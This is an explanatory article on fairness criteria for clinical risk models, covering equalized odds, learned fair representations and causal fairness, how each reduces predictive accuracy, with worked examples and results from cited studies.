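# Equalized odds and learned fair representations in clinical prediction: what they cost in accuracy and how causal methods compare

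## Clinical risk models and the disparities in their data

A clinical risk model uses a patient's health record to estimate the probability that the patient will develop a particular disease. Hospitals use these estimates to decide who should get a test, closer monitoring or a place in a prevention program. Developers fit the models to past records, which reflect unequal living conditions and unequal care, so the models' predictions can repeat those disparities.

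Researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed many remedies. Equalized odds requires a model to make errors at the same rates in every group of patients. Learned fair representations re-encode each patient's data so that group membership is hard to recover. Both can greatly reduce accuracy. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) tested the two remedies on four diseases, and most of the resulting models ranked patients no better than chance. Models built with some causal methods, and with some methods that only dropped input variables, kept most of their accuracy.

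### What a risk model takes in and puts out

Kashyap and colleagues studied four prediction tasks (heart attack, lupus, type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia) using a database of about 5.3 million patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York. One task was to predict heart attacks in patients who already have ischemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries restrict the heart's blood supply. They included patients with a diagnostic code for the disease and at least two years of records. They excluded anyone who had had a heart attack in the previous six months, so that the model could not score well by detecting an event already on file. Restricting the task to people with heart disease makes it harder, because nearly all of them have the familiar risk factors, so those factors no longer distinguish one patient from another.

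The inputs are the patient's clinical history (such as diagnoses, drugs and procedures), gender, race, and the number of days per year the patient had contact with the hospital. A foundation model, a large neural network pre-trained to predict the next entry in the hospital's records, condenses the clinical history into 768 numbers. Logistic regression forms a weighted sum of these numbers and the other inputs and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. This is the probability that a code for heart attack, rather than the heart attack itself, will occur during an emergency or inpatient visit within one year of the prediction. The outcome follows the definition in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025).

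Researchers use a model trained this way, with no fairness intervention, as the baseline for measuring how much any intervention reduces accuracy. The model outputs a probability, but a clinic usually needs a yes or a no, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the model flags a patient. Kashyap and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best combination of catching true cases and not flagging other patients.

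### How to judge the predictions

The base rate is the share of patients in a group who have the outcome. The true positive rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags.

*Machine learning model predicts T2D risk up to 10 years before onset* (McNulty, 2026) describes a diabetes model that shows how the base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate interact. The one-year base rate was 1.01 percent. At a threshold of 1.2 percent predicted risk, the true positive rate was 80 percent and the false positive rate was 19 percent. Among 10,000 people, about 101 would develop diabetes, and the model would flag 81 of them. It would also flag about 1,880 of the 9,899 who would not develop the disease. Only about one in 24 flagged people would develop diabetes, even though the true and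 false positive rates look respectable. When an outcome is rare, even a small change in the false positive rate affects many people.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it lowers both. To judge a model without settling on one threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, with ties counting half:

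AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

Here S₁ is the score of the patient with the outcome, and S₀ is the score of the patient without it. A perfect ranking gives 1.0. The baseline model for heart attack reached 0.812, so it ranked about 81 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

If a model gives every patient the same score, every pair is a tie, so the first term is zero, the second is one half, and the AUROC is 0.5. The area under the curve is also 0.5, because any threshold flags either everybody or nobody. The plot therefore has only two points, at opposite corners, and the straight line between them has half the square beneath it. Random scores also give 0.5 on average. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the model tends to rank patients in the wrong order.

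Clinicians need a model to be well calibrated as well as good at ranking patients. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome. For example, about three of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 3 percent should turn out to have the disease. Dividing every prediction by ten would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. Conversely, a model that assigns the base rate to everyone is perfectly calibrated on average but useless for telling patients apart. The diabetes model's average predicted risk was 1.03 percent, against 1.01 percent observed, which is reassuring mainly because its AUROC was also high, at 0.883.

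Calibration errors also need to be compared with the base rate. For heart attacks in a slightly broader group of patients at the Columbia hospital, Jeanselme and colleagues found average calibration errors between 0.001 and 0.004 across seven models. The models' Brier scores, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, were all about 0.011. A model that predicted the base rate p for everyone would score p(1 − p), which puts the base rate here at roughly 1 percent. An error of 0.004, though small in absolute terms, is therefore more than a third of the average patient's risk.

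### How disparities enter the record

Any of these measures can differ between groups defined by a characteristic such as sex or race, which fairness researchers call the sensitive attribute. Systemic disparities enter health records in at least three ways, which require different responses.

Some groups are sicker because of the conditions in which they live. Type 2 diabetes, for example, is more common among Black people than white people, probably because of differences in socioeconomic status, as Kashyap and colleagues note. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) analyzed 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US federal research program that links questionnaires to health records. After adjustment for age, people who had delayed care or had trouble affording it reported 14 of the 15 most common conditions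 more often than people with no such difficulty. Because participants reported these conditions themselves, gaps in hospital records cannot explain the result. The direction of cause is less certain, since people who are ill have more care to delay and more bills to pay. To the extent that the extra illness is real, a model that predicts higher risk for the disadvantaged group is correct, and pulling the two groups' predictions together would hide a genuine need.

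Patients with less access to care also tend to have thinner records, because a hospital cannot record a condition in a patient who never comes in. According to *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, most American record systems also do not capture care outside their own network. Zink and colleagues measured the resulting gaps by comparing what participants reported with their records. Among people who said they had hypertension, the diagnosis was missing from the record for 47 percent of those with delayed or cost-constrained care and 41 percent of the others. The same pattern held for 29 of the 37 conditions they examined. Self-reports also contain errors, but those errors could produce this pattern only if they differed by access to care.

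Thin records then affect predictions. Zink and colleagues trained a model to predict new cases of type 2 diabetes over two years and found no significant difference in AUROC between the access groups. But at the chosen threshold, the true positive rate was 66.4 percent for people with standard care, 58.2 percent for those with cost problems and 57.0 percent for those who had delayed care. Adding self-reported conditions to the inputs raised the rate for people with cost problems to 69.4 percent, which suggests that missing entries caused at least part of the gap. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 0.6 percent of the 52,046 people in the sample, or about 310, developed diabetes. Each group's rate is therefore based on few cases, and the paper's margins of under one percentage point look too narrow.

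The heart-attack models have a similar weakness. Jeanselme and colleagues divided patients into thirds by how often they had contact with the hospital. For the best conventional model, the AUROC in one third differed by 0.261 from that in all other patients, compared with a gap of 0.022 between men and women. Foundation models narrowed the contact-frequency gap to between 0.08 and 0.20, which is still large. An audit by sex alone would have missed this larger gap, although frequent visits may partly reflect severe illness and not just good access.

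Finally, doctors may diagnose the same illness differently in different patients. Women's heart attacks often produce symptoms that clinicians do not expect, so clinicians diagnose the heart attack late or miss it. Kashyap and colleagues also cite evidence that clinicians diagnose schizophrenia too often in Black patients. In such cases the outcome labels contain the clinicians' mistakes, and a model can achieve a high AUROC by reproducing them.

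An analyst cannot tell from the record alone which of these processes occurred, and their effects can cancel out. Suppose that 30 percent of patients with poor access to care have hypertension, compared with 27 percent of other patients. If the diagnosis is missing for 47 percent of those with hypertension in the first group and 41 percent in the second, as in the All of Us data, the recorded base rate will be about 16 percent in both groups.

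### Group, individual and causal fairness

In their review *What is Fair?*, Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) count more than two dozen definitions of fairness in machine learning for health and sort most of them into three families.

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, equalized odds requires equal true and false positive rates, and other criteria require equal calibration. An analyst can check these with only the predictions, the sensitive attribute and, for most of them, the recorded outcomes. This probably helps explain why group criteria dominate in health research. Gao and colleagues observe that demographic parity is nonetheless rare there because diseases such as heart disease really do occur at different rates in men and women. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point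 out in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* that the criteria conflict except in special cases, so developers usually cannot impose them all together. Group statistics also do not show why two groups differ, which matters when the cause could be illness, missing data or misdiagnosis.

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar patients alike. For example, two intensive care patients with the same signs of sepsis should receive about the same risk score, whatever their race. To apply this rule, someone must define a numerical measure of how similar two patients are, and Xu and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to practical use. Health records make similarity harder to measure because two equally ill people can have quite different records if one of them has seldom seen a doctor.

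Causal fairness requires that the sensitive attribute not influence the prediction along paths that people judge unfair. The analyst draws a diagram of how the attribute, the clinical record and the outcome affect one another, then decides which connections are acceptable. For example, a model might score a woman's risk lower because of her sex itself or because her clinical history differs from a man's, and these two paths need separate judgments. Kashyap and colleagues favor causal methods partly because they allow the bias already in the data to be compared with the bias in the model, which comparing error rates between groups does not. These methods rely on assumptions about cause and effect that the data cannot fully confirm, and an incorrect diagram produces incorrect estimates of unfairness.

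A model that gives every patient the same score meets the fairness criteria of all three families. It satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, treats similar patients alike, and blocks every causal path from the sensitive attribute to the prediction, but its AUROC is 0.5. Fairness results therefore mean little without a measure of how much predictive performance remains. On the heart-attack task, the AUROC ranged from 0.814 down to 0.479 across the interventions that Kashyap and colleagues tested. The questions for each family are how much predictive performance it loses and whether the loss comes from the fairness criterion itself, the algorithm that enforces it, or the way researchers tuned that algorithm.

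## How equalized odds is imposed on a clinical model

Developers can equalize a model's true and false positive rates across groups by changing how they train it or by adjusting its decisions after training. These two approaches can reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

### The definition, for flags and for risk scores

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalized odds as a conditional independence. Write Y for the outcome (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not), G for the patient's group, and Ŷ for the model's decision (1 for a flag). The model satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ is independent of G given Y. For two groups, a and b, this comes to two equations:

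P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

The upper equation makes the true positive rates equal across groups, and the lower one makes the false positive rates equal. Clinicians call the true positive rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false positive rate "specificity", so *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* states the criterion as identical sensitivity and specificity across groups.

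A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates across groups. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, applied it to UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish young children. UTICalc recommends collecting urine by catheter when the predicted risk is 2 percent or more. At that threshold, the original version caught about 95 percent of infections but also flagged about 65 percent of uninfected children. Equal opportunity compares only the share of infections caught in Black children and in other children, while equalized odds would also compare how often uninfected children in each group are catheterized unnecessarily.

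Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds allows a model to flag more patients in a group with more disease, and a perfect model always satisfies it. A group with base rate p has an overall flag rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. If two groups share both rates, their flag rates differ by

(p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR).

The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model flags patients with and without the outcome equally often, in which case it performs no better than chance. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) likewise found, in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, that enforcing both criteria requires equal base rates or a random classifier.

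For a risk score S, equalized odds means that S is independent of G given Y. Any threshold then produces the same true and false positive rates in every group, so the groups have identical ROC curves, the plots of true against false positive rate whose area is the AUROC. Equal AUROCs do not guarantee equalized odds, because curves of different shapes can have the same area under them. Curves of the same shape do not guarantee it either. If a score of 0.03 in one group marks the same point on the curve as 0.05 in the other, a common threshold gives the two groups different error rates. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" rather than identical.

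A model cannot satisfy equalized odds exactly in practice because developers see only a sample of patients. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, give the example of one group with two cases and another with three. The true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the smaller group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the larger, so the rates match only if the model flags all the cases or none. Even if the rates matched in the sample, they would almost certainly differ in the population.

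Developers therefore accept some tolerance, often on the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) uses the average odds difference, which is the mean of the two signed gaps. This average can hide a real disparity. If one group has a true positive rate 0.1 higher and a false positive rate 0.1 lower than the other, the average is zero, even though the model makes both kinds of error less often for that group.

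### Adjusting a finished model

Hardt and colleagues proposed keeping the trained model unchanged and adjusting only how its output becomes a decision. To fit the adjustment, the developer needs the model's outputs, the group labels and the recorded outcomes for a sample of patients. The adjusted decision for each new patient then depends only on the model's output and the patient's group.

If the model outputs only yes or no, the adjustment consists of two probabilities for each group: the probability of flagging a patient whom the model flagged, and the probability of flagging one whom it did not. Changing these probabilities changes the group's false and true positive rates. The developer finds the pairs of rates that every group can reach and picks the pair with the lowest expected loss from errors. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves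 quickly.

Take two groups of 1,000 patients. Group A has 200 cases, a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Group B has 100 cases, a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.2. No adjustment of the yes-or-no output can raise B's true positive rate to 0.8 while holding its false positive rate at 0.2, because the output does not contain the information. The developer can, however, bring A down to B. For each patient in A, keep the model's decision with probability 2/3, and otherwise ignore it and flag the patient with probability 0.2. A's new rates are

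TPR = (2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.6

FPR = (2/3 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.2

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 160 | 120 | 60 |
| Cases missed | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Patients flagged without the outcome | 160 | 160 | 180 |

The model now satisfies equalized odds, but A's missed cases have doubled from 40 to 80 and B has gained nothing. Critics call this levelling down.

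The developer could instead raise B's true positive rate to 0.8 by flagging half of B's unflagged patients at random. B's missed cases would fall from 40 to 20. But B's false positive rate would rise to 0.6, and A's would have to rise to match. Across both groups, the number of flagged patients who don't have the outcome would triple from 340 to 1,020.

The best common point depends on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. In this example, bringing A down to B is best if one missed case is as bad as roughly 2 to 11 false alarms. Below that range it is best to flag nobody, and above it to flag everybody. A developer who minimizes the number of errors weights both kinds equally, and would therefore end up with a useless model that flags nobody. That result would come partly from the equal weighting, since flagging nobody makes fewer errors (300) than even the original model (420).

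When the model gives a risk score, the developer can set a separate threshold for each group. Each threshold corresponds to one point on that group's ROC curve, so a single threshold per group produces equalized odds only where the curves meet. At any other point, at least one group needs two thresholds. The clinic always flags patients above the upper threshold, never flags those below the lower one, and flags those in between at random with a fixed probability.

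### Adding a penalty during training

The other main route changes the model itself. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimize the average prediction loss, a measure of how far the predicted risks are from the outcomes. Penalty training minimizes

average prediction loss + λ × V

where V measures the violation of equalized odds and λ, the penalty weight, is a number of zero or more that the developer chooses. At each step, the training program scores a batch of patients and sorts them by group and outcome. It then measures how far the groups' scores differ among patients with the outcome, and again among those without it. It adds λ times these differences to the loss and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total.

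The true and false positive rates are awkward to use directly for V because they change only when a patient's score crosses the threshold. Small changes in the parameters usually leave the rates unchanged, so the rates don't show which way to adjust the parameters. Developers therefore often use a smoother measure instead. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested two such measures on hospital and insurance records. One was the squared difference between each group's mean prediction and the overall mean, calculated separately for patients with and without the outcome. The other was the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between whole distributions of predictions.

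The choice matters because two groups can have the same mean score but different error rates. Suppose every case in one group scores 0.3, while the cases in a second group are split evenly between scores of 0.1 and 0.5. Both means are 0.3, but a threshold of 0.4 catches none of the cases in the first group and half of those in the second.

When λ is zero, training produces the baseline model. As λ increases, training produces models with smaller violations but larger prediction losses. A model that gives everyone the same score has no violation, so when λ is large enough, it becomes difficult to find a model with a lower combined loss.

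How large λ must be before a constant model scores better than a useful one depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 1 percent, a model that predicts 1 percent for everyone has an average log loss, the usual training loss for such models, of 0.056. Suppose a useful model reduces this to 0.046 but has a violation of 0.1. Its log loss is only 0.010 lower, so at any λ above 0.1 the constant model has the lower total of log loss plus λ times the violation. Other models may do better than both, but when a disease is rare, a λ that looks small can outweigh a model's entire gain in prediction.

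Developers cannot calculate the right λ directly from the data, so they try a range of values. Pfohl and colleagues used ten, from 0.001 to 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A larger λ usually reduced the violation. In one model of hospital readmission, however, penalizing the difference in predictions between men and women who were readmitted left that difference slightly larger at λ = 10 (0.0069) than at λ = 0 (0.0056).

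A penalty has two practical advantages over threshold adjustment. The trained model needs no coin flips, and developers can leave group membership out of its inputs, since only the penalty uses it. But a penalty discourages unequal error rates without guaranteeing equal ones. Kashyap and colleagues used a penalty in their four-disease comparison, adding a term to the loss for differences in true and false positive rates. The chance-level predictions they reported for equalized odds therefore come from penalty training and are not direct evidence about threshold adjustment.

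Yu and colleagues proposed reweighting the training data so that cases and non-cases carry equal total weight within each group. In the two-group example, each case would count as much as four non-cases in A and nine in B. For logistic regression, this guarantees that the average odds difference on the training data is zero when it is calculated from predicted probabilities instead of flags. The reweighting also makes the model behave as though half of all patients had the disease, so the predicted risks are far too high unless someone recalibrates them.

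### When adjusting afterwards falls short

Threshold adjustment can use only the information that remains in the finished model's output, and Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which almost none remains. In a clinical version, half of patients have a disease, sex matches disease status in 95 percent of all patients, and a blood test matches it in 90 percent. Sex and the test result are independent given disease status.

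The most accurate yes-or-no model uses sex alone, flagging every patient of one sex and none of the other, and is wrong 5 percent of the time. Because its decisions don't vary within each sex, no adjustment to them can separate the sick from the healthy. The only way to equalize the error rates is to give every patient the same chance of being flagged, which raises the error rate to 50 percent. A model that ignored sex and followed the blood test would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of 10 percent.

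The developer can avoid this failure by keeping the predicted probabilities. For the sex with more disease, the probability is 99 percent after a positive test and 68 percent after a negative one. For the other sex, it is 32 percent and 0.6 percent. If the threshold is 50 percent for both sexes, the test result does not affect anyone's classification. If it is 80 percent for the sex with more disease and 10 percent for the other, every classification matches the test result.

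Hardt and colleagues proved in general that if the score equals the true probability of the outcome given all the inputs, some adjustment of it is at least as accurate as any other equalized-odds model built on those inputs. If the score's error rates within each group are close to those of the true probability at every threshold, the adjusted model is nearly as accurate as the best one. With real models, the adjusted version can be much less accurate than the best. Woodworth and colleagues showed that a model restricted to very few variables may again use sex instead of the blood test, and no later adjustment can recover the information in the test.

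Tang and Zhang (2022) proved in *Attainability and Optimality* that the best yes-or-no classifier trained under an equalized-odds constraint is at least as accurate as the best one made by adjusting a finished classifier. Training may not find the best constrained classifier, though, and Woodworth and colleagues proved that finding it is computationally intractable in general.

Threshold adjustment has done best in experiments. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings of each. They suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to threshold adjustment because competing methods often started from a better model or met only a looser version of the criterion. To correct this, they removed the fairness constraint from every trained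 model by choosing the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to reach each level of fairness. On every dataset, this adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

Five of the datasets came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The sixth was a survey of medical spending with 49,075 records, used to predict which people would use health services at least ten times in a year. It gave the least certain results, probably because it was the smallest. None of the tasks involved predicting a diagnosis from hospital records, where a model may be further from the true probabilities. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate starting model had been trained with a fairness method. The results therefore support starting from the most accurate risk score available, however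 the developer obtained it.

### The smallest loss that equalized odds requires

The group ROC curves limit how much accuracy a model must lose to satisfy equalized odds, provided it may use group membership at prediction time.

For a given risk score and each group g, let T_g(x) be the highest true positive rate the group can reach at a false positive rate of x. Each threshold on the score gives one point, and choosing at random between two thresholds gives the points on the straight line between theirs. The curve T_g is therefore concave, meaning it never falls below a line between two of its own points. It also never falls below the diagonal, where the true positive rate equals x, because flagging patients at random achieves that rate. Mixing the model's decisions with random ones reaches every point between the curve and the diagonal.

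Now take the lowest of the group curves at each false positive rate:

m(x) = the smallest T_g(x) among all groups g

The point (x, m(x)) lies on or below every group's curve, so the developer can bring every group to it. All groups then have a false positive rate of x and a true positive rate of m(x), which is equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues identified this lowest curve as, in effect, the ROC curve of the adjusted model. It has no dents either, and a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell then guarantees a single randomized score with exactly this curve in every group. The attainable AUROC is the area beneath it:

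AUROC = ∫₀¹ m(x) dx

This area is at least 0.5, because m(x) is never less than x. It equals 0.5 only if the lowest curve runs along the entire diagonal. If the lowest curve touches the diagonal anywhere between the two ends, at least one group's curve touches it there too. A concave curve that ends at the top right corner, never goes below the diagonal and touches it partway must be the diagonal throughout, so the model already predicts that group at chance. So if the original score is better than chance in every group, some score that satisfies equalized odds is also better than chance.

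If one group's curve lies below all the others, the attainable AUROC is that group's AUROC. In the two-group example, the yes-or-no output gives an AUROC of 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B, so the adjusted model reaches 0.7.

Equalized odds reduces accuracy more when the groups' ROC curves cross. Suppose that in one group a model identifies 60 percent of the cases without any false alarms and ranks everyone else at random. In the other group, it rules out 60 percent of the patients without the disease without missing any cases, and ranks everyone else at random. Both groups have an AUROC of 0.8, but the area under whichever curve is lower at each false positive rate is 0.71, which is a considerable loss, though still far above chance.

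With a gap as small as the 0.022 between men and women in Jeanselme and colleagues' heart-attack model, and with curves of similar shape, equalizing the two sexes should lower AUROC by a few hundredths. The loss measured over all patients together could be somewhat larger, because the baseline model's overall AUROC also reflects how well it ranks members of the higher-risk sex above members of the other. In an extreme example from Woodworth and colleagues, a classifier that uses sex alone looks excellent overall but is at chance within each sex.

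The argument depends on using group membership at prediction time. Without it, the developer must apply the same adjustment to every patient. In the two-group example, let u be the probability of flagging a patient whom the model flagged, and v the probability of flagging one whom it did not. The true positive rates are v + 0.8(u − v) in A and v + 0.6(u − v) in B. They are equal only if u = v, which means ignoring the model. A developer could still retrain on the full record and might do better, but the guarantee no longer holds. This restriction is realistic in medicine. UTICalc's developers removed race from the calculator in 2022 because of concerns about racial bias, and setting separate thresholds for Black and other children would reintroduce it.

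### Equalized odds without randomization

Random decisions are hard to defend in a clinic because two patients with identical records could receive different care. Tang and Zhang acknowledge this concern for high-stakes decisions and recommend criteria focused more closely on individuals in such cases. They also warn that people could use a randomized model in ways that make its decisions deterministic again, and the error rates would then generally no longer be equal.

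Tang and Zhang worked out when a classifier without randomization can satisfy equalized odds. Every group must contain both flagged and unflagged patients. Among patients with the outcome, the inputs that lead to a flag must be equally common in every group, and the same must hold among patients without the outcome. They consider these conditions restrictive, because a rule chosen for accuracy will rarely meet them by accident. They prove that with randomization, a developer can always derive a non-trivial equalized-odds classifier from a non-trivial one under mild assumptions. By the ROC argument, "non-trivial" has to mean better than chance within every group, since the classifier that used sex alone was accurate overall but could not be repaired.

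Developers can avoid randomization in several situations. If the groups' ROC curves match, a separate fixed threshold for each group is enough. If the curves only cross, fixed thresholds at the crossing point also work, although the error rates there may be a poor compromise. Equal opportunity never needs randomization when scores are continuous, because each group can reach any true positive rate with a single threshold.

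Allowing a small difference between groups can also remove the need for random decisions. Cruz and Hardt extended the linear program to let the groups' error rates differ by up to a chosen amount. In their illustration, exact equality required random decisions, but with an allowed difference of 0.05 the best solution used none, and each group's threshold moved closer to the most accurate one for that group.

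## How learned fair representations work and what they discard

A learned fair representation changes a model's input rather than constraining its errors, as equalized odds does. The developer trains an encoder that turns each patient's record into a new set of numbers, which should hide the patient's group but keep the information that predicts the outcome.

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the approach for a setting where an impartial organization builds the encoder and a second organization, such as an insurer, trains its own models on the encoded records. Nobody has to trust the second organization, because it never receives the information it might misuse.

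### Prototypes and the training loss

The encoder describes each patient by resemblance to a set of prototypes. A prototype is an invented patient with a value for every input variable, and training adjusts those values. The distance between patient x and prototype v_k is

d(x, v_k) = Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_ki)²

where the weight α_i sets how much input variable i counts. The encoder converts the distances into probabilities:

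M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

These probabilities are the patient's new representation. They add up to 1, and the nearest prototype gets the largest. Each prototype also has a predicted risk w_k between 0 and 1. The patient's predicted risk is the average of the prototypes' risks, weighted by the probabilities:

ŷ(x) = Σ_k M_k(x) w_k

Suppose a patient is at distances of 1 and 3 from two prototypes with risks of 2 and 20 percent. The patient maps to these prototypes with probabilities of 88 and 12 percent, so the predicted risk is 4.1 percent.

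Training chooses the prototypes, their risks and the distance weights that minimize

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

The three terms, with n running over the training patients and y_n for the recorded outcome, are

L_z = Σ_k | average M_k in group a − average M_k in group b |

L_x = Σ_n ‖x_n − Σ_k M_k(x_n) v_k‖²

L_y = −Σ_n [ y_n log ŷ_n + (1 − y_n) log(1 − ŷ_n) ]

L_z measures parity and is zero when both groups use every prototype equally on average. Raising its weight, A_z, pushes training to move or merge prototypes that mainly one group uses, even if those prototypes identify sick patients well.

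L_x measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original record. Raising its weight, A_x, preserves more of the record, which keeps the encoded data useful for other predictions. But it also preserves details that reveal the group or are irrelevant to the outcome, so it competes with the other two terms.

L_y is the log loss of the predictions, and raising its weight, A_y, favors accuracy over the other two aims. Zemel and colleagues fixed A_x at 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10 for A_y and A_z, as well as zero for A_z.

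The balance between the terms also depends on the number of patients, because L_x and L_y are sums over patients while the parity term, L_z, is at most 2. If a developer keeps the same weights on a dataset ten times larger, the parity term counts for about a tenth as much relative to the others, unless the software averages L_x and L_y over patients.

### What the encoding hides and what it loses

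Because the predicted risk is a weighted sum of the M_k, two groups with the same average M_k also have the same average predicted risk. This is demographic parity only for averages. Suppose every patient in group a has a 50 percent probability for each of two prototypes, while half the patients in group b belong almost entirely to one prototype and half to the other. Both groups have the same average M_k, so L_z is zero. If the prototypes' risks are 0 and 40 percent, everyone in group a gets a risk of 20 percent, while patients in group b get about 0 or 40 percent. A threshold of 30 percent flags nobody in group a and half of group b. The encoding also reveals each patient's group, since only patients in group a have evenly split probabilities.

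Zemel and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the group from the encoding, and its accuracy fell well toward the 50 percent of random guessing. In their census data, the average use of any prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. But a linear model can only exploit differences in the averages, which training had already removed. The test confirms that the parity term worked on new people, but it doesn't show whether a more flexible model could recover the group.

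The encoding discards much more than group membership. With ten prototypes, the 768 numbers that summarize a clinical history in the Columbia study would become ten probabilities. Two patients with the same ten probabilities get the same prediction, however different their histories. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from compression, and would occur even without the parity term (A_z = 0). To measure how much accuracy is lost to fairness alone, researchers would need to compare the encoder with and without the parity term, because a comparison with the baseline model includes both losses.

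The encoding keeps some information that is useful for other predictions. Zemel and colleagues trained an encoder to predict income in the census data, then used its output to predict age. Accuracy fell by less than 7 percent compared with using the original data, and the gap between men and women in the predictions fell by more than 97 percent.

### Individual or group fairness

Kashyap and colleagues classify the prototype method as individual fairness. Zemel and colleagues say it achieves both individual and group fairness, but the only fairness term in its loss is a group criterion.

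The formal definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. A model f is fair in this sense if, for every pair of patients x and x′,

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different the patients are for the task, and D measures how differently the model treats them. Dwork and colleagues wanted d to be public and open to debate, and thought a regulator or civil rights organization might supply it. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) points out that a model can satisfy the definition and still discriminate if d uses the sensitive attribute, directly or indirectly.

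The prototype method learns its distance measure by minimizing the training loss, without requiring anyone to judge whether that measure is fair. The formula for M_k is smooth, so patients in the same group with nearly identical records get similar encodings. How similar depends on the weights α_i, and large weights can separate close neighbors sharply. Zemel and colleagues also gave each group its own weights, so two patients whose records differ only by sex can get different encodings, which individual fairness is usually meant to prevent.

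Separate weights are sensible because a distance that suits one sex may group patients of the other badly. Heart attacks, for example, often cause different symptoms in women and men.

Zemel and colleagues tested individual fairness by comparing each person's prediction with those of the most similar people in the original data. Their method gave similar people more consistent predictions than the alternatives did on all three datasets. But a model that predicts the same risk for everyone would get a perfect score on this test.

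The two kinds of fairness also conflict when disease rates differ between groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that treating similar people alike produces demographic parity only if the groups are close in earthmover distance, which is the smallest average change that would make one group's members match the other's. Suppose 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of another have a disease, and the distance d between patients separates the sick from the well. To flag equal shares of both groups, a model must miss some sick patients in the first group or flag some healthy ones in the second, so it treats patients with the same health differently.

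Predicted risks also become less accurate. If the average prediction is 15 percent in both groups, it is a quarter too low for the first group and half too high for the second.

Zemel and colleagues acknowledged that the quantity a model predicts may really be related to group membership, and that their framework could handle this only by fixing a different quota for each group. They considered a better solution an important open problem.

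### The base-rate lower bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum cost for demographic parity. If a model flags the same share of patients in groups a and b, then

Err_a + Err_b ≥ |p_a − p_b|

where Err is the share of a group that the model classifies wrongly and p is the group's base rate. The bound applies to every encoder and every model built on it.

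To prove this, let r be the share of patients the model flags in each group. In a group with base rate p, the share flagged and the share with the outcome differ by |p − r|, so the model must misclassify at least that share of the group. The two groups' error rates therefore sum to at least |p_a − r| + |p_b − r|, which is at least |p_a − p_b|.

With base rates of 20 and 10 percent, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 5 percent or more. The table shows the fewest possible errors with 1,000 patients in each group, for a model with perfect information about who is ill.

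| Patients flagged in each group | Missed cases in group a | Healthy patients flagged in group b | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Parity costs this perfect model 100 errors among 2,000 patients. A useless model that flags nobody also satisfies parity, and it makes 300.

For rare outcomes, the bound is very weak. With base rates of 1.2 and 0.8 percent, it requires at least 4 errors among the 2,000 patients, while a model that flags nobody makes 20. The base rate for heart attack in the Columbia data is roughly 1 percent. If the rates for the two sexes differed by this much, the bound would still allow a nearly perfect model, so it cannot explain why a model would fall to chance.

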